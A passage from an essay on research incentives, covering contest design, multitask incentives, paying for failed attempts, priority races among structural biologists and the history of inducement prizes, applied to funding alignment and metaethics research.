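The arithmetic treats one person's effort as a perfect substitute for another's. On a problem where nobody knows which approach will work, a third entrant with a different approach may be worth much more than extra hours from the first two. A neglected problem also has too few people working on it already, which is a reason not to turn anyone away. However, a promise to admit only a few contestants could attract people whom an open contest would put off. A researcher may spend a year learning metaethics for an even chance of a prize, but not for a one-in-fifty chance.

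### When nobody knows whether a problem can be solved

In Taylor's model, contestants compete to produce the best work by a deadline. In a race to solve a stated problem, contestants may also doubt that a solution exists, and each failure makes them more doubtful. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2017) studies how a sponsor who needs only one solution should run such a race.

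A sponsor can give the whole prize to the first person who succeeds and announce any success at once. Halac and colleagues show that it is sometimes better to keep all results secret until the deadline and then divide the prize equally among everyone who succeeded, but that making only one of these changes does not help.

For example, two researchers might have two rounds to attempt a problem that has an even chance of being soluble. If it is soluble, each attempt has a 60% chance of success. An attempt costs 9, and the prize is 100. Both researchers try in the first round. In the public race, if neither succeeds, both find out, and the chance that the problem is soluble falls to about 14%. Another attempt would then earn at most 8.3 on average, less than it costs, so both give up. The overall chance of a solution is 42%.

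If results are kept secret and the prize is shared, a researcher who fails in the first round does not know whether the other succeeded. There is a 17% chance that the other did, in which case the problem is soluble and another attempt has a 60% chance of earning half the prize. This possibility raises the average return from trying again to 9.9, which is more than the cost. Any researcher who fails the first time therefore tries again, and the overall chance of a solution rises to nearly 49% for the same prize.

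Neither secrecy nor sharing the prize helps on its own. If the first winner takes everything, a researcher can win only if the other has failed, even in a secret contest, so the possibility that the other has succeeded does not encourage further work. Sharing the prize in a public contest encourages further work only after someone has solved the problem.

Halac and colleagues compare contests that never give a later success a larger share of the prize than an earlier one, and show when each design is best. The public race is best if nobody would keep working for half the prize even after learning that the problem was soluble. Secrecy and sharing are best if everyone would keep working for an equal share after learning that all the others had succeeded. Between these cases, the sponsor should stay silent until a certain number of people have succeeded, then announce that they have. The best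 number of contestants also varies, and is three in one of their examples.

This matters for alignment because researchers draw conclusions from each other's failures. If several able people have given up on a problem, a newcomer may reasonably suspect that it is hopeless. Secrecy would prevent this discouragement, but it would also hide the useful lessons of failed attempts, which the model leaves out. The design also requires someone who can recognise a success, and it offers no advantage if the contestants' approaches are so different that one person's failure is no evidence about another's chances.

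### Rewarding what can be measured

A funder can often measure only part of a researcher's work. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) shows that strong rewards for the measurable part pull effort away from the rest when the tasks compete for the worker's time or attention. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores has less reason to encourage curiosity, which the tests do not measure.

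Suppose a researcher divides 40 hours a week between experiments, which the funder can count, and conceptual work, which the funder cannot assess. The researcher enjoys both but tires of each, so the *n*th hour of either is worth 40 − *n* to them. On a flat salary, they spend 20 hours on each. A bonus of *b* per hour of experiments changes the split to 20 + *b*/2 hours of experiments and 20 − *b*/2 hours of conceptual work. With a bonus of 20, the split is 30 to 10, and with a bonus of 40, the researcher spends all 40 hours on experiments.

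If experiments and ideas are useful only in combination, one can measure the project's value by multiplying the two numbers. The value falls from 400 with no bonus to 300 with the smaller bonus and zero with the larger. The funder therefore does best by offering no bonus, even though the researcher responds to bonuses exactly as the funder would expect.

The example assumes that the researcher is willing to do conceptual work without a reward. This is plausible for many people who choose alignment research, but someone who cared only about money would do little on a salary. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest separating the jobs, so that some people do the measurable tasks under strong incentives while others do the rest on a salary. For alignment, this favours hiring people to do conceptual work full time over hoping that researchers whose careers depend on publishing experiments will do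 it on the side.

A prize for metaethics could cause the same trouble within a single problem. Judges who cannot tell whether an answer is right may reward what they can check, such as formal rigour or knowledge of the literature. Entrants would then have a reason to work on those things and spend less time looking for the right answer.

### Paying for failed attempts

In Lazear and Rosen's model, workers cannot choose between safe and risky projects. Lazear and Rosen remark in a footnote that workers who dislike risk tend to be too cautious. A prize can offset this caution, but it may have to be enormous.

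Suppose a researcher can choose between a safe project that pays 1 with a chance of 0.9 and a risky one that pays *x* with a chance of 0.1. Failure pays nothing. The researcher's utility is the square root of pay, so each extra unit of money adds less utility than the one before. The safe project gives an expected utility of 0.9 × √1 = 0.9. The risky one gives 0.1 × √*x*, so *x* must reach 81 to make the projects equally attractive. The funder's expected cost is then 0.1 × 81 = 8.1, nine times that of the safe project.

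If the funder also pays 0.5 for a failed attempt at the risky project, the prize *x* must satisfy 0.9 × √0.5 + 0.1 × √*x* = 0.9, so *x* is about 7. The researcher is as well off as before, but the funder spends far less on average.

| Payment for failure | Payment for success | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 8.1 |
| 0.5 | about 7 | about 1.15 |
| 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The last row, a salary, is the cheapest because luck averages out across a funder's many projects but not for a researcher with only one.

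The objection is that paying for failure also pays for idleness. Someone who does nothing fails every time and collects 0.5, which is worth 0.71 in utility. If real work lowers the researcher's utility by 0.3, an honest attempt is worth 0.6, so idleness is the better choice. With a prize alone, an idler gets nothing. The objection therefore matters when the funder cannot observe effort, but even rough checks would answer it in this example. If the funder catches one idler in six and pays them nothing, idleness is worth slightly less than 0.6. The checks could be regular discussions with someone who knows the subject, or a written account of what the researcher tried and why it failed.

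A funder also has to know which projects were risky, a difficulty that O'Connor (2019) raises in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*. In this example, if researchers can pass off a failed safe project as a failed risky one, the funder pays 0.5 for every failure. This makes the safe project more attractive, so the prize for the risky one must rise from 7 to about 11. The expected cost of the risky project is then about 1.57, still far below the 8.1 expected when the funder refuses to pay for failure.

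Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, argue that the problem of idleness helps explain why science is too cautious. In a large field, colleagues see a scientist's publications but not the hours worked or the risks taken. An unpublishable result may therefore mean that the scientist tried something risky or that the scientist did very little. Withholding credit for failure encourages hard work but also discourages risk-taking. Much larger rewards for major discoveries could offset this, but they would leave many hard-working scientists with little reward for their efforts.

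In the main numerical example, the chance of a publishable result is *e*(1 − *r*), where *e* is effort and *r* is risk, both between 0 and 1. Published results have an average value of *r*, so expected output is *er*(1 − *r*). This peaks at 0.25, with full effort and a risk of one half. A planner who cared mainly about output could reach this level by giving very large rewards for the best discoveries. When scientists set their own rewards, they choose a more even distribution, and output falls to about 0.203. They accept this loss of almost a fifth because the added security leaves them better off.

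Gross and Bergstrom find that observing effort is enough to remove the distortion, even if nobody can observe risk. The community can then pay everyone who works hard the same, whatever the result, so nobody has a financial reason either to play safe or to take risks. This works only if scientists who are paid equally for either choice prefer the more valuable project. People who joined a field to prevent a catastrophe might well have that preference. An institute can observe effort much better than a scattered profession can, which makes salaried posts a natural way to support risky work.

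The model assumes identical scientists who each carry out one project. Gross and Bergstrom's proof that the community chooses too little risk covers only the case where effort affects the chance of publication but not the quality of what scientists publish. For the more realistic case, they give a numerical example but no general proof. Stephen Curry of the Research on Research Institute, replying in *Can scientific productivity be optimized?*, doubts that scientists who take greater risks are more likely to make important discoveries. The model assumes they are, since its published results become more valuable on average as risk rises. If Curry is right, a funder who pays for risk itself may get mostly failures.

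The conflict between rewarding effort and rewarding risk explains why many funders run programmes for risky research yet ask applicants what they produced with their last grant. Journals that publish null results (studies that find no effect) can protect scientists who take risks. Gross and Bergstrom expect these journals to help more with surveys and clinical trials than with mathematical or theoretical work. A failed argument in metaethics may have no obvious place in such a journal.

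### Judging before or after the work

A grant committee judges a proposal before anyone has done the work, while a journal or a prize committee judges the result. In *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research while ex ante review discourages it*, Gross and Bergstrom (2021) show that this difference alone can change what scientists study. They assume that research has value when it changes what people believe.

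Their example is a definitive test for life on Mars. Of scientists in the field, 70% are almost certain that there is none, and 30% are almost certain that there is. The result is worth 1 to a scientist it proves wrong and 0 to one whose view it confirms. A scientist who believes in Martian life expects the test to surprise 70% of colleagues and so values publishing the result at 0.7. A scientist who does not believe in it expects to surprise 30% and values publishing at 0.3.

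Suppose the scientist must first apply for a grant. Reviewers who judge the test by what they would learn themselves all value it at 0, because each is sure of the answer. Reviewers who judge it by what the rest of the field would learn value it at 0.42 on average, since 70% of them put it at 0.3 and 30% at 0.7. Gross and Bergstrom infer that a funder's instructions to reviewers matter, and that a panel discussion can help by showing reviewers how far their colleagues disagree.

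In a simulation, each scientist picked the most promising of 15 questions. Those who wanted to publish chose questions on which they disagreed with most of their colleagues, while those who wanted a grant chose questions that the field considered open. A scientist who expects an unlikely idea to succeed can benefit from that belief once the result is in, but not while reviewers are judging a proposal by their own beliefs. Even scientists who wanted to publish avoided questions that the field considered nearly settled, because colleagues would dismiss a surprising result as a fluke.

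Some evidence suggests that scientists feel held back by grants. In a survey cited by Gross and Bergstrom, 78% of researchers who had received rapid funding for COVID-19 work said that steadier and less restricted funding would change their research direction "a lot". In *Choose Your Moments*, a choice experiment with active biomedical researchers, scientists preferred projects on which reviewers disagreed, whereas funding agencies typically go by the average score. This suggests that reviewers' caution is not the only constraint. An agency could fund bolder work from the same reviews by giving weight to disagreement.

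These results favour prizes and retroactive funding for unpopular ideas, but the model does not fit metaethics well. Gross and Bergstrom assume that scientists with different beliefs agree on what each result would show. Philosophers often disagree about what an argument shows, so finishing the work may not change anybody's mind. Rewarding work only after it is judged also leaves the researcher to bear the loss if it fails. To get people to pursue unpopular ideas, a funder may need to pay them during the work without asking reviewers to predict the answer.

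### Who takes the risks

A field may need some researchers who attempt major breakthroughs and others who make steady progress. Heesen (*The credit incentive to be a maverick*, 2019) doubts that credit can produce the right mixture. In Heesen's model, a project has an impact *c*, a chance of success *p* and a speed *λ*, and a researcher can improve one of these only by giving up some of the others. Expected credit per unit of time is *c* × *p* × *λ*. Heesen proves that each researcher has exactly one best choice, which depends on what that person is good at.

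One of Heesen's hypothetical scientists does best with a 52% chance of success and an impact of 0.38, and another with a 38% chance and an impact of 0.52. If credit rises with the square of impact, both become more ambitious, aiming for impacts of 0.53 and 0.64. The reward shifts everyone in the same direction. If 30% of a community are suited to ambitious work and the ideal share is 60%, changing credit cannot raise the share to 60%.

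This conclusion depends on researchers keeping the same abilities and the same people staying in the field. Heesen cites evidence that scientists' productivity is roughly constant on average over a career, but a field can still recruit different people. O'Connor models a community in which success determines which approaches spread. In simulations of 1,000 rounds each, the community became more likely to favour risk-taking as the payoff for risky success rose. A larger reward could therefore slowly change the mixture by affecting who stays and whom newcomers imitate, even if it could not change anyone's abilities.

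Extra credit for impact can also worsen the division of labour. Strevens defends credit in proportion to impact because it spreads researchers well across separate problems. Heesen points out that a reward for ambition departs from this rule. In the earlier example of ten researchers and two problems, credit equal to value gave a total expected value of 2.17. If credit equals the square of value, the reward for the hard problem rises from 5 to 25. All ten researchers then choose it, and the total falls to 2.01.

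## What observed priority races cost and what they do to quality

In most models of scientific races, whoever finishes first gets the whole reward. This is hard to check against real races because scientists who lose often drop the project without leaving a trace. Even when both teams publish, their papers seldom answer exactly the same question. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, avoid both problems by looking at structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules.

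### How a database reveals races

A structural biologist usually grows crystals of a protein, fires X-rays at them and builds a model of the molecule that fits the data. The scientist must upload the model to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before journals will publish a paper about it. The archive records the date of the upload and the date it makes the model public, usually two to six months later, when the paper comes out. Between those dates, rival teams cannot see the model or tell that it exists. If no paper appears within a year, the archive releases the model anyway, so abandoned projects are visible too.

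Hill and Stein count two projects as a race if both teams deposited models of the same or a very similar protein before the archive released either one. Each team had therefore finished without seeing the other's result, and the loser would probably have been first if the winner had not existed. They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects. In one, a team at Leiden University collected its X-ray data seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine, but the Irvine team deposited its model a week before Leiden and published in *Science*. Leiden's nearly identical model came out two months later in a less prestigious journal. Over five years, the Irvine paper received 52 citations and the Leiden paper 39.

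Comparing winners with losers shows the effect of losing only if the winners were not simply better scientists. Luck, such as a slow reviewer, determines much of the order but not all of it. About 28% of winning projects came from a top-50 university, compared with 22% of losing ones. However, the two groups' models were about equally good, and the teams' records predicted only about 6% more citations for the winners. When Hill and Stein adjusted for the teams' backgrounds, the estimated citation loss fell only from about 25% to 21%.

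### What the losers lose

That 21% loss, measured over five years, is far smaller than the total loss that most models assume. The losing paper gets about 44% of the two papers' combined citations. Losing lowers a paper's chance of appearing in a top-ten journal from 32% to 26%, but it lowers the chance of being published at all by less than 3 percentage points.

Hill and Stein trace most of the citation loss to editors and reviewers rather than readers. When both papers appeared in ranked journals, the scooped one received 16% fewer citations, but only 4% fewer after adjusting for journal. Scooped papers occasionally appear in journals such as *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, but 90% of those were already under review when the rival's result came out. Papers released within a month of the winning paper lost no citations, while those about eight months behind lost 50%, although teams that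 far behind may differ in other ways.

Losing a race also affects careers. Over the next five years, scooped scientists were about 6% less likely than winners to deposit another structure, and their later work received 20% fewer citations. Scooped novices, whose first paper was at most seven years old, received 34% fewer citations to their later work and were 12% less likely to publish in the life sciences again. Some of the citation loss probably comes from people who stopped publishing. The estimates for ten years after the race are smaller and too imprecise to show whether the damage lasts. But a neglected field that recruits mostly beginners could lose some of them after one lost race.

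Reputation can outweigh priority. The winning team received about 55% of the citations when the teams were evenly matched, 65% when it had a strong record and its rival was lesser known, and only 46% when those positions were reversed. The quality of the models does not explain the difference. This fits Rubin and Schneider's simulations, in which well-connected scientists got more credit for identical discoveries.

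Hill and Stein also looked at teams that had collected their data but not yet deposited a model when a rival's came out. These teams took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams scooped after depositing. They often added more structures, wrote more about what the protein does, and used the winner's model to help build their own. They still received 28% fewer citations than the winner. The data cover only teams that carried on, but they suggest that scientists who learn early that they have lost can move to a related, less crowded question.

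### How much scientists fear being scooped

Scientists have long worried about being scooped. In a 1974 survey by the sociologist Warren Hagstrom, nearly two-thirds said they had been scooped at least once, and a third were moderately to very concerned about being scooped on their current work. When Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, respondents on average estimated a 27% chance of being scooped between submission and publication, and expected a scooped paper to receive 59% fewer citations than the paper that beat it.

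In the archive's records, the chance is 3% and the loss is 21%. For projects most like the one in the survey question, they are 8% and about 14%. Only 9% of the scientists contacted replied, and they may have been thinking of a broader kind of rival than the archive can identify. Even so, respondents seem to expect much worse consequences than scientists actually suffer.

These fears may do some good by moving researchers toward harder problems. In the earlier example of ten researchers, three choose the easy problem A and seven choose the harder, more valuable problem B if only the first solver gets credit. If later solvers each get 79% as much credit as the first, in line with the actual loss, crowding barely reduces a researcher's expected credit. All ten then choose A, because each can expect at least 0.257 from A and at most 0.25 from B. The total expected value falls from 2.17 to 0.97.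 If the researchers expect later solvers to get only 41%, in line with the survey, four choose A and six choose B, for a total of 2.08.

Hill and Stein hope their results will ease scientists' worries, but in this example, accurate beliefs would make the division of labour much worse. The example assumes that credit for later solvers adds to the total. If it instead comes out of the first solver's credit, each person's expected share doesn't change, and the split stays at three and seven. Nobody has measured how many citations the winners would have received without a rival.

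### Why promising proteins get hasty work

Fear of being scooped can also make scientists rush. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, model a scientist who decides how much to invest in starting a project and then how long to work on it before publishing. Apart from a discount for delay, the expected credit is

*P* × *Q*(*m*) × [*πa* + (1 − *π*)*b*],

where *P* is the project's potential and *Q*(*m*) its quality after *m* months of work. The chance of finishing first is *π*, and *a* and *b* are the rewards for first and second place. More time raises the quality but lowers the chance of winning. High potential leads more scientists to invest in starting the project, so each is more likely to have a rival and stops work sooner. The most important projects therefore get the most hurried work.

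For example, suppose hurried work achieves 80% of a project's potential and careful work achieves all of it. A careful scientist always loses to a hurried rival, and two hurried scientists each have an even chance of winning. With no rival, careful work earns 1 unit of credit and hurried work earns 0.8. Against a hurried rival, a scientist who expects to lose 59% of the credit by finishing second will hurry, because careful work would earn 0.41 and hurried work 0.56. If finishing second loses only 21% of the credit, careful work is better, earning 0.79 instead of 0.72. But if careful work puts the scientist eight months behind and halves the credit, hurrying is better again.

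To test the model, Hill and Stein examined the first structure deposited for each of about 20,000 proteins. They estimated a protein's potential by predicting citations from what scientists knew beforehand, such as which organism the protein came from and how many papers already discussed it. These predictions explain only about 18% of the variation in citation rank.

They measured quality by combining three scores that the archive calculates or checks itself. The first is the resolution of the X-ray data, much like the resolution of a photograph. The second measures how well the model fits about 10% of the data, which the scientist sets aside while building it. The third counts implausible angles in the protein's backbone. None of these scores depends on how interesting or important the protein is.

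Hill and Stein compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. The more promising proteins were about 60% more likely to be in a race. Scientists deposited their structures about two and a half months sooner after collecting the data, and the structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. Quality also fell as potential rose among projects led by the same scientist, so the pattern isn't entirely due to careless scientists choosing important proteins. The evidence on speed is weaker because the difference was not statistically significant among projects led by the same scientist, and the dates leave out the time spent growing crystals.

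Promising proteins might have lower-quality structures because they are harder to solve. Adjusting for the size of the molecule reduced the difference in quality by only about a tenth, but size is an incomplete measure of difficulty. Structural-genomics groups, which are large publicly funded projects that aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible, provide a better comparison. They have less reason to race, and only 19% of their structures have a published paper, against 83% for other scientists. These groups spent slightly longer on promising proteins than on others. The quality of their structures also fell as potential rose, but less steeply than other scientists' did.

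Hill and Stein estimate from the difference between the groups that competition lowers the quality of the promising proteins by about 0.4 standard deviations. The estimate assumes that promising proteins are harder to the same degree for both groups. Hill and Stein think the true effect may be larger, because the structural-genomics groups probably race a little too.

They also ran an experiment in which 309 structural biologists answered questions about an imaginary project. Those told a rival was very likely said they would submit a paper in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told a rival was unlikely. The first group also planned slightly fewer checks. In a larger survey covering fields from ecology to optics, researchers in every field said they would work faster against a rival, and in most fields they planned fewer checks. These answers may differ from what researchers do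 in real projects, but they suggest that structural biologists are not unusual in how they respond to competition.

### What it costs to repair hasty work

The best later version of each structure closes about three-quarters of the quality gap that Hill and Stein attribute to racing. But the first improvement takes 3.1 years on average and usually requires new crystals, so the later team has to start almost from scratch. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, at about $120,000 per structure. The higher figure counts every repeated structure, including those that brought no improvement, and some of the work would probably have happened without racing.

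In Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don't Want to Get Scooped—and It's Hurting Science* (2025), Hill suggests that society may be willing to accept the lower quality of protein structures produced in priority races. A rough structure can be enough to understand what a protein does. Designing a drug usually requires a better one, and about 35% of the structures from scientists outside the structural-genomics groups miss a suggested resolution threshold.

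Whether haste is wasteful depends on how easily others can build on the result. Hill and Stein contrast protein structures with a survey of egg proteins from more than 700 bird species, published in 1960. If its author had rushed out a survey of half as many species, someone else could have added the rest without repeating any work. Some alignment research, such as a list of ways a training method can fail, resembles the survey. A badly designed experiment on a large model is more like a protein structure based on a poor crystal, because correcting it may mean rerunning the whole experiment.

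### Protection for scooped papers

Some journals try to reduce the penalty for coming second. In *The importance of being second*, PLOS Biology Staff Editors (2018) announce that the journal will consider papers that confirm or extend a recently published study. According to PLOS Biology's *Journal Information*, authors have six months after the first paper appears to submit theirs, which must be at least as rigorous, and the journal will not consider "preliminary placeholder studies". According to *Complementary Research*, PLOS, the journal's publisher, now offers six months' protection more widely and covers authors scooped by a preprint, a paper posted online before peer review.

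Other schemes start the protection when authors post their own preprint. EMBO Press, a publisher of biology journals, disregards competing papers that appear after that date or after submission. Review Commons, a service that arranges peer review before authors choose a journal, got all its affiliated journals to offer the same protection in 2021 and began to require preprints in return. These schemes remove the need to rush through peer review, but authors may still rush to post a preprint. Many may not use the protection, since 80% of the structural biologists Hill and Stein surveyed said they rarely or never circulate a paper before a journal publishes it.

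There is little evidence on whether these policies improve research. PLOS reports that the scooped studies its editors considered were thorough and high-quality, but this does not show that the policy made authors more careful. Protection may also carry a stigma. One publisher agreed to share its data on scooped papers with Hill and Stein only if it was not named, because it did not want to be known for publishing them.

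A funder could offer similar protection on a neglected problem by paying every team that independently reaches the answer within a set period. In the example of ten researchers, suppose later solvers of B get 79% as much credit as the first, while only the first solver of A gets any. Two people then choose A and eight choose B, which is the best possible split. Protecting both problems led everyone to choose A, so a funder who wants to draw people to the neglected problem should protect only that one.

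### What carries over to alignment

Hill and Stein expect racing to lower quality where researchers agree on which problems are important, where coming second earns much less credit, and where quality depends on steady work rather than sudden breakthroughs. Alignment researchers disagree about which problems matter, and those working on a neglected problem have few rivals, so they have little reason to rush. On the least promising proteins, ordinary laboratories produced work about as good as the structural-genomics groups did.

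A large prize could change this. If a funder announced that a problem is important and paid only the first solver, it would create the conditions under which protein scientists cut corners. Metaethics may depend more on breakthroughs than crystallography does, but a philosopher still needs time to look for objections to a new argument, and a deadline or a rival makes it tempting to skip that work.

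Races in philosophy might be less intense, because two papers on the same question are rarely interchangeable. Hill and Stein make this point about economics, where a paper on the minimum wage doesn't necessarily scoop the next one. But they note that repeating a result may be worth less in theoretical fields than in experimental ones, which could increase the penalty for coming second.

Hasty work is less likely to be repaired in alignment than in structural biology, where anyone can look up a protein structure's quality scores and see whether it needs redoing. Few alignment problems have such agreed scores, and metaethics has none. A hurried argument there could mislead people for years, and nobody could measure how much the race had lowered its quality.

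Structural biologists once had an informal custom for avoiding rushed work. A scientist who had grown crystals of a protein would announce it, and others usually left that scientist to finish the work. In Hill and Stein's model, this is the right time to end a race, because the uncertain part is over and a second team adds nothing. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarce. It might be easier to maintain in a small field, but metaethics has no comparable milestone. A promising start there is only weak evidence that the team can finish, so keeping others away could leave the problem with people who are stuck.

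## The historical record of prizes for solving a stated problem

Structural biologists race one another without an organiser, but a sponsor can also start a race by offering an inducement prize, a reward announced in advance for solving a stated problem. Governments, learned societies and foundations have done this for three centuries, mostly for machines and mathematical proofs. Judges can check these far more easily than an answer in metaethics, so the record shows how prizes work under fairly good conditions.

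### The longitude prize

In 1714 the British Parliament offered £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so a navigator can work out longitude by comparing local time with the time at home. The full reward required accuracy to half a degree on a voyage to the West Indies, so a clock could be wrong by at most two minutes on arrival.

John Harrison, a clockmaker, solved the problem in the 1750s after decades of experiments. On a voyage to Jamaica that began in 1761, his watch was wrong by about five seconds. But the law also required a method to be "practicable and useful at sea", and the Board of Longitude, which administered the reward, doubted that one watch met this condition. The result might have been luck, and the navy would gain little if only Harrison could make such a watch. The Board wanted him to explain how the watch worked and to show that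 other craftsmen could copy it. Harrison thought the Board was inventing new conditions.

Scholars still disagree about how to describe the outcome. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas write in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (2011) that Harrison received part of the prize in 1773 after a bitter dispute, while Khan writes in *Prestige and Profit* (2017) that the sponsor never paid it. Both descriptions are defensible, because Parliament voted Harrison money in 1773 but the Board never declared a winner.

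Anyone could check the watch's accuracy, so the dispute was over the meaning of "useful". The terms of a metaethics prize would need several words as open to dispute as that one. Contestants who expect such disputes will value the prize less, just as they would if they expected judges to miss a correct answer.

Harrison might have built the watch without the prize, so his success does not show how much the prize contributed. Answering that question requires studying many prizes, including ones that nobody won.

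### A century of farm machinery

Brunt and colleagues studied the competitions that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held at its annual shows from 1839 to 1939. Inventors entered 15,032 machines and implements, and the society made 1,986 awards. It published a list of prizes a year before each show, and its judges and engineers tested the entries. They ran reaping machines on working farms and measured how hard a team had to pull each plough. In 1877 the judges withheld a gold medal for a sheaf-binding machine because none of the entries worked well enough. An improved version of one entry won the medal the following year.

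A higher number of patents in the categories with prizes would not show that the prizes worked, because a society may offer prizes where inventors are already busy. The agricultural society accidentally provided a way around this problem. By the mid-1850s it had more entries than it could test, so it arranged its prizes in a three-year cycle, with tools for tillage and drainage in the first year, machines for growing and harvesting crops in the second, and machines for preparing crops and animal feed in the third.

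From 1856 to 1872, the prizes rotated among kinds of machine, with ploughs due for a prize every third year. If patents for each kind of machine rose when its turn came, the prizes are the most plausible cause, because good ideas for ploughs are unlikely to have followed the same schedule by chance.

Brunt and colleagues compared each of twelve categories of machinery with itself over time, allowing for changes that affected all of them in a given year. Both money and medals were followed by more entries and patents. The effects were larger during the years of rotation, perhaps because inventors had longer to prepare. The prizes also seem to have raised the quality of patents, which Brunt and colleagues judged by whether the owner paid £50 to keep the patent in force after three years. Owners paid this fee for only about a quarter to a third of patents.

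Some of the increase in patents may be due to timing. Inventors often applied for a patent in the year they showed a machine, and an inventor with a new plough had good reason to wait for the plough competition to show it. Showing a machine in public also gave its inventor a reason to patent it, even if it had existed for years. Public showing cannot explain the whole increase, though, because patents also rose among inventors who never entered the competitions. Brunt and colleagues think these inventors learned from the prizes which problems were important.

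### Why medals did more than money

The gold medal attracted more entrants than any other award, and medals also had the largest effect on patents. The published version of the study, *Inducement prizes and innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012), also describes medals as particularly effective. This is encouraging for a funder with little money, but there are two reasons for caution.

The evidence that prizes had an effect is better than the evidence that medals had a larger effect than cash. The society announced only 16 gold medals in the years covered by the data, so a few unusual competitions could account for much of the medal result. Six of the medals were for harvesting machinery, where American machines were far ahead of British ones and inventors could see what was possible. The rotation determined when each category came up, but the society could still choose the size and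 form of the prize.

Manufacturers entered because a medal showed the society's approval, which helped them sell machines to farmers. Farmers came to the shows in large numbers, and the median attendance was about 100,000. The average cash prize was only about a third of the price of a single machine of the winning design, and manufacturers complained in 1848 that even the winners did not recover their costs. A medal for metaethics would not attract customers. It could help a philosopher get a job or a grant, but only if the people who award those respected the judges.

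The trials that earned the agricultural society this respect cost about £2,000 a year in the 1870s, when the largest single prizes it had offered were £500. The society charged non-members a small entry fee to discourage frivolous entries and refunded it if the machine was new, whether or not the machine worked. Established manufacturers objected that the contests encouraged newcomers to compete with them, which suggests that an unknown inventor could win.

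### Where the extra effort came from

A prize can raise the number of inventions in its category by creating new effort or by drawing inventors away from other work. A prize for a neglected problem is meant to draw them away, although economists usually discount gains made this way because they come with losses elsewhere.

Brunt and colleagues looked for redirection by following people who invented more than once. In the 2011 version of their paper, they found no statistically significant tendency for inventors to switch to a category when it had a prize, and concluded that redirection could not explain the increase in innovation. In the abstract of the 2012 version, however, they attribute part of the increase to redirection.

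Suppose a prize for reapers leads to ten extra patents, three of them from people who would otherwise have improved ploughs. The net gain is seven inventions for someone who cares about farm machinery in general, but nearly ten for someone who thinks the country has too few reapers and plenty of ploughs. If the published version is right, a funder of neglected problems can take some comfort from the diverted inventions, which economists would subtract from the prize's benefit.

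It is less clear how far from their own fields a prize will draw inventors. A plough maker already has the workshop and most of the skills needed to make a reaper, but an engineer who trains language models would have much more to learn before working on metaethics. Brunt and colleagues found that prizes drew new effort, which might be the better model for alignment, since a prize could bring in philosophers who would otherwise not have worked on it.

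The agricultural society gave up strict rotation in the 1870s because the rotation treated all kinds of machinery much alike, including some in which progress had stalled. Its journal had also printed a complaint in 1868 that a good invention might have to wait two years for its trial. Despite these drawbacks, a funder with prizes for several alignment problems could learn a lot by offering them on a fixed schedule. Without one, it would be hard to tell whether a prize had drawn researchers to a problem or had been offered for one they were already turning to.

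### Prizes that inventors ignored

The Royal Society of Arts had tried the same idea a century earlier with much less success. From 1754 it published lists of things it wanted people to invent. The 1798 list had more than 240 items, ranging from textile machines to ways of preserving cabbages. Khan matched several thousand of the society's awards from 1750 to 1850 with patent records and biographical information about the applicants.

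The society initially refused to give prizes for patented inventions, so inventors with something valuable to sell usually chose a patent instead. That left the society with inventions that buyers did not want. Khan found that its prizes were negatively related to the areas where important technology later appeared. The society eventually accepted that its efforts had been futile and began campaigning for a better patent system.

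Many of the society's prizes attracted no claimants. It proposed 5,932 between 1754 and 1782 but paid only about a third of them. In 1763 it offered over £18,000 in cash, and the next year it paid out £2,200. It probably expected to pay less than it offered, since its income could not have covered the full amount.

Judging was another weakness. Critics, including members, accused the committees of favouring applicants with influential friends. The society responded by barring people from decisions in which they had a stake. It also required the chair of each prize committee to come from outside the profession concerned, so a chemist could not chair the committee on chemistry. This reduced favouritism, but the chair might then know little about the subject. Henry Trueman Wood, a former secretary of the society, thought the committees' underlying task was impossible because it required them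 to foresee where industry and science were going.

Differences between the two societies may explain why Khan's results seem to contradict those of Brunt and colleagues. The agricultural society let inventors hold a patent and win a prize for the same machine, while at the Society of Arts the prize replaced the patent, which was the most valuable reward for a good invention. The agricultural society also tested machines that farmers already wanted to buy, while the Society of Arts tried to guess what the country would need.

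Inventors' preference for patents does not apply directly to metaethics, where nobody can patent an argument, but able researchers still have alternatives to prizes. A philosopher can publish in a leading journal, and an alignment researcher can take a well-paid job at an AI company. A prize that required entrants to keep their work out of journals, or to submit it in a form that no journal would accept, would mainly attract people without these alternatives. A funder can avoid this by letting entrants also receive every other kind of credit for their work.

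Wood's complaint is harder to answer. The sponsor of an inducement prize has to say in advance what would count as a solution, and when a problem is badly understood, the sponsor may pose the wrong question. Awards for finished work avoid this because the judges can wait to see what turns out to matter.

### Entrants who spend more than the prize

In 2004 the X Prize Foundation paid $10 million for the first privately built spacecraft to carry people to the edge of space twice within two weeks. This contest, the Ansari X Prize, inspired many imitators. *Economics of Innovation* (2012), a blog post, quotes what Brunt and colleagues concluded about it in their published paper. They point out that such large prizes rest on the assumption that inventors respond to large sums, yet research usually costs more than the prize is worth.

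The $10 million X Prize drew 26 competing teams. If they had been evenly matched and had cared only about the money, none would have spent more than about $385,000, or 1/26 of the prize. The winning team spent more than $20 million, most of it from the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. Entrants must have wanted something else, such as fame, a future business in space travel, or a spacecraft. Some may also have been too optimistic about their chances.

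A prize seems to bring in several times its own value in research, though some of that spending would have happened anyway, and much of it pays for teams whose work nobody uses. Teams also have to find the money before they can win any, which limits who can enter.

Philosophical work takes time, even though it doesn't require expensive equipment such as rockets. Suppose ten researchers each give up a $100,000 salary to spend a year on a problem. Together they forgo $1 million, so a $500,000 prize would cover only half their costs even if someone were certain to win it. The other half would have to come from savings, an employer or a grant. The X Prize teams had hopes of a market and a great deal of publicity to make up the difference, but a metaethics prize would offer much less of either.

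### A million dollars for a theorem

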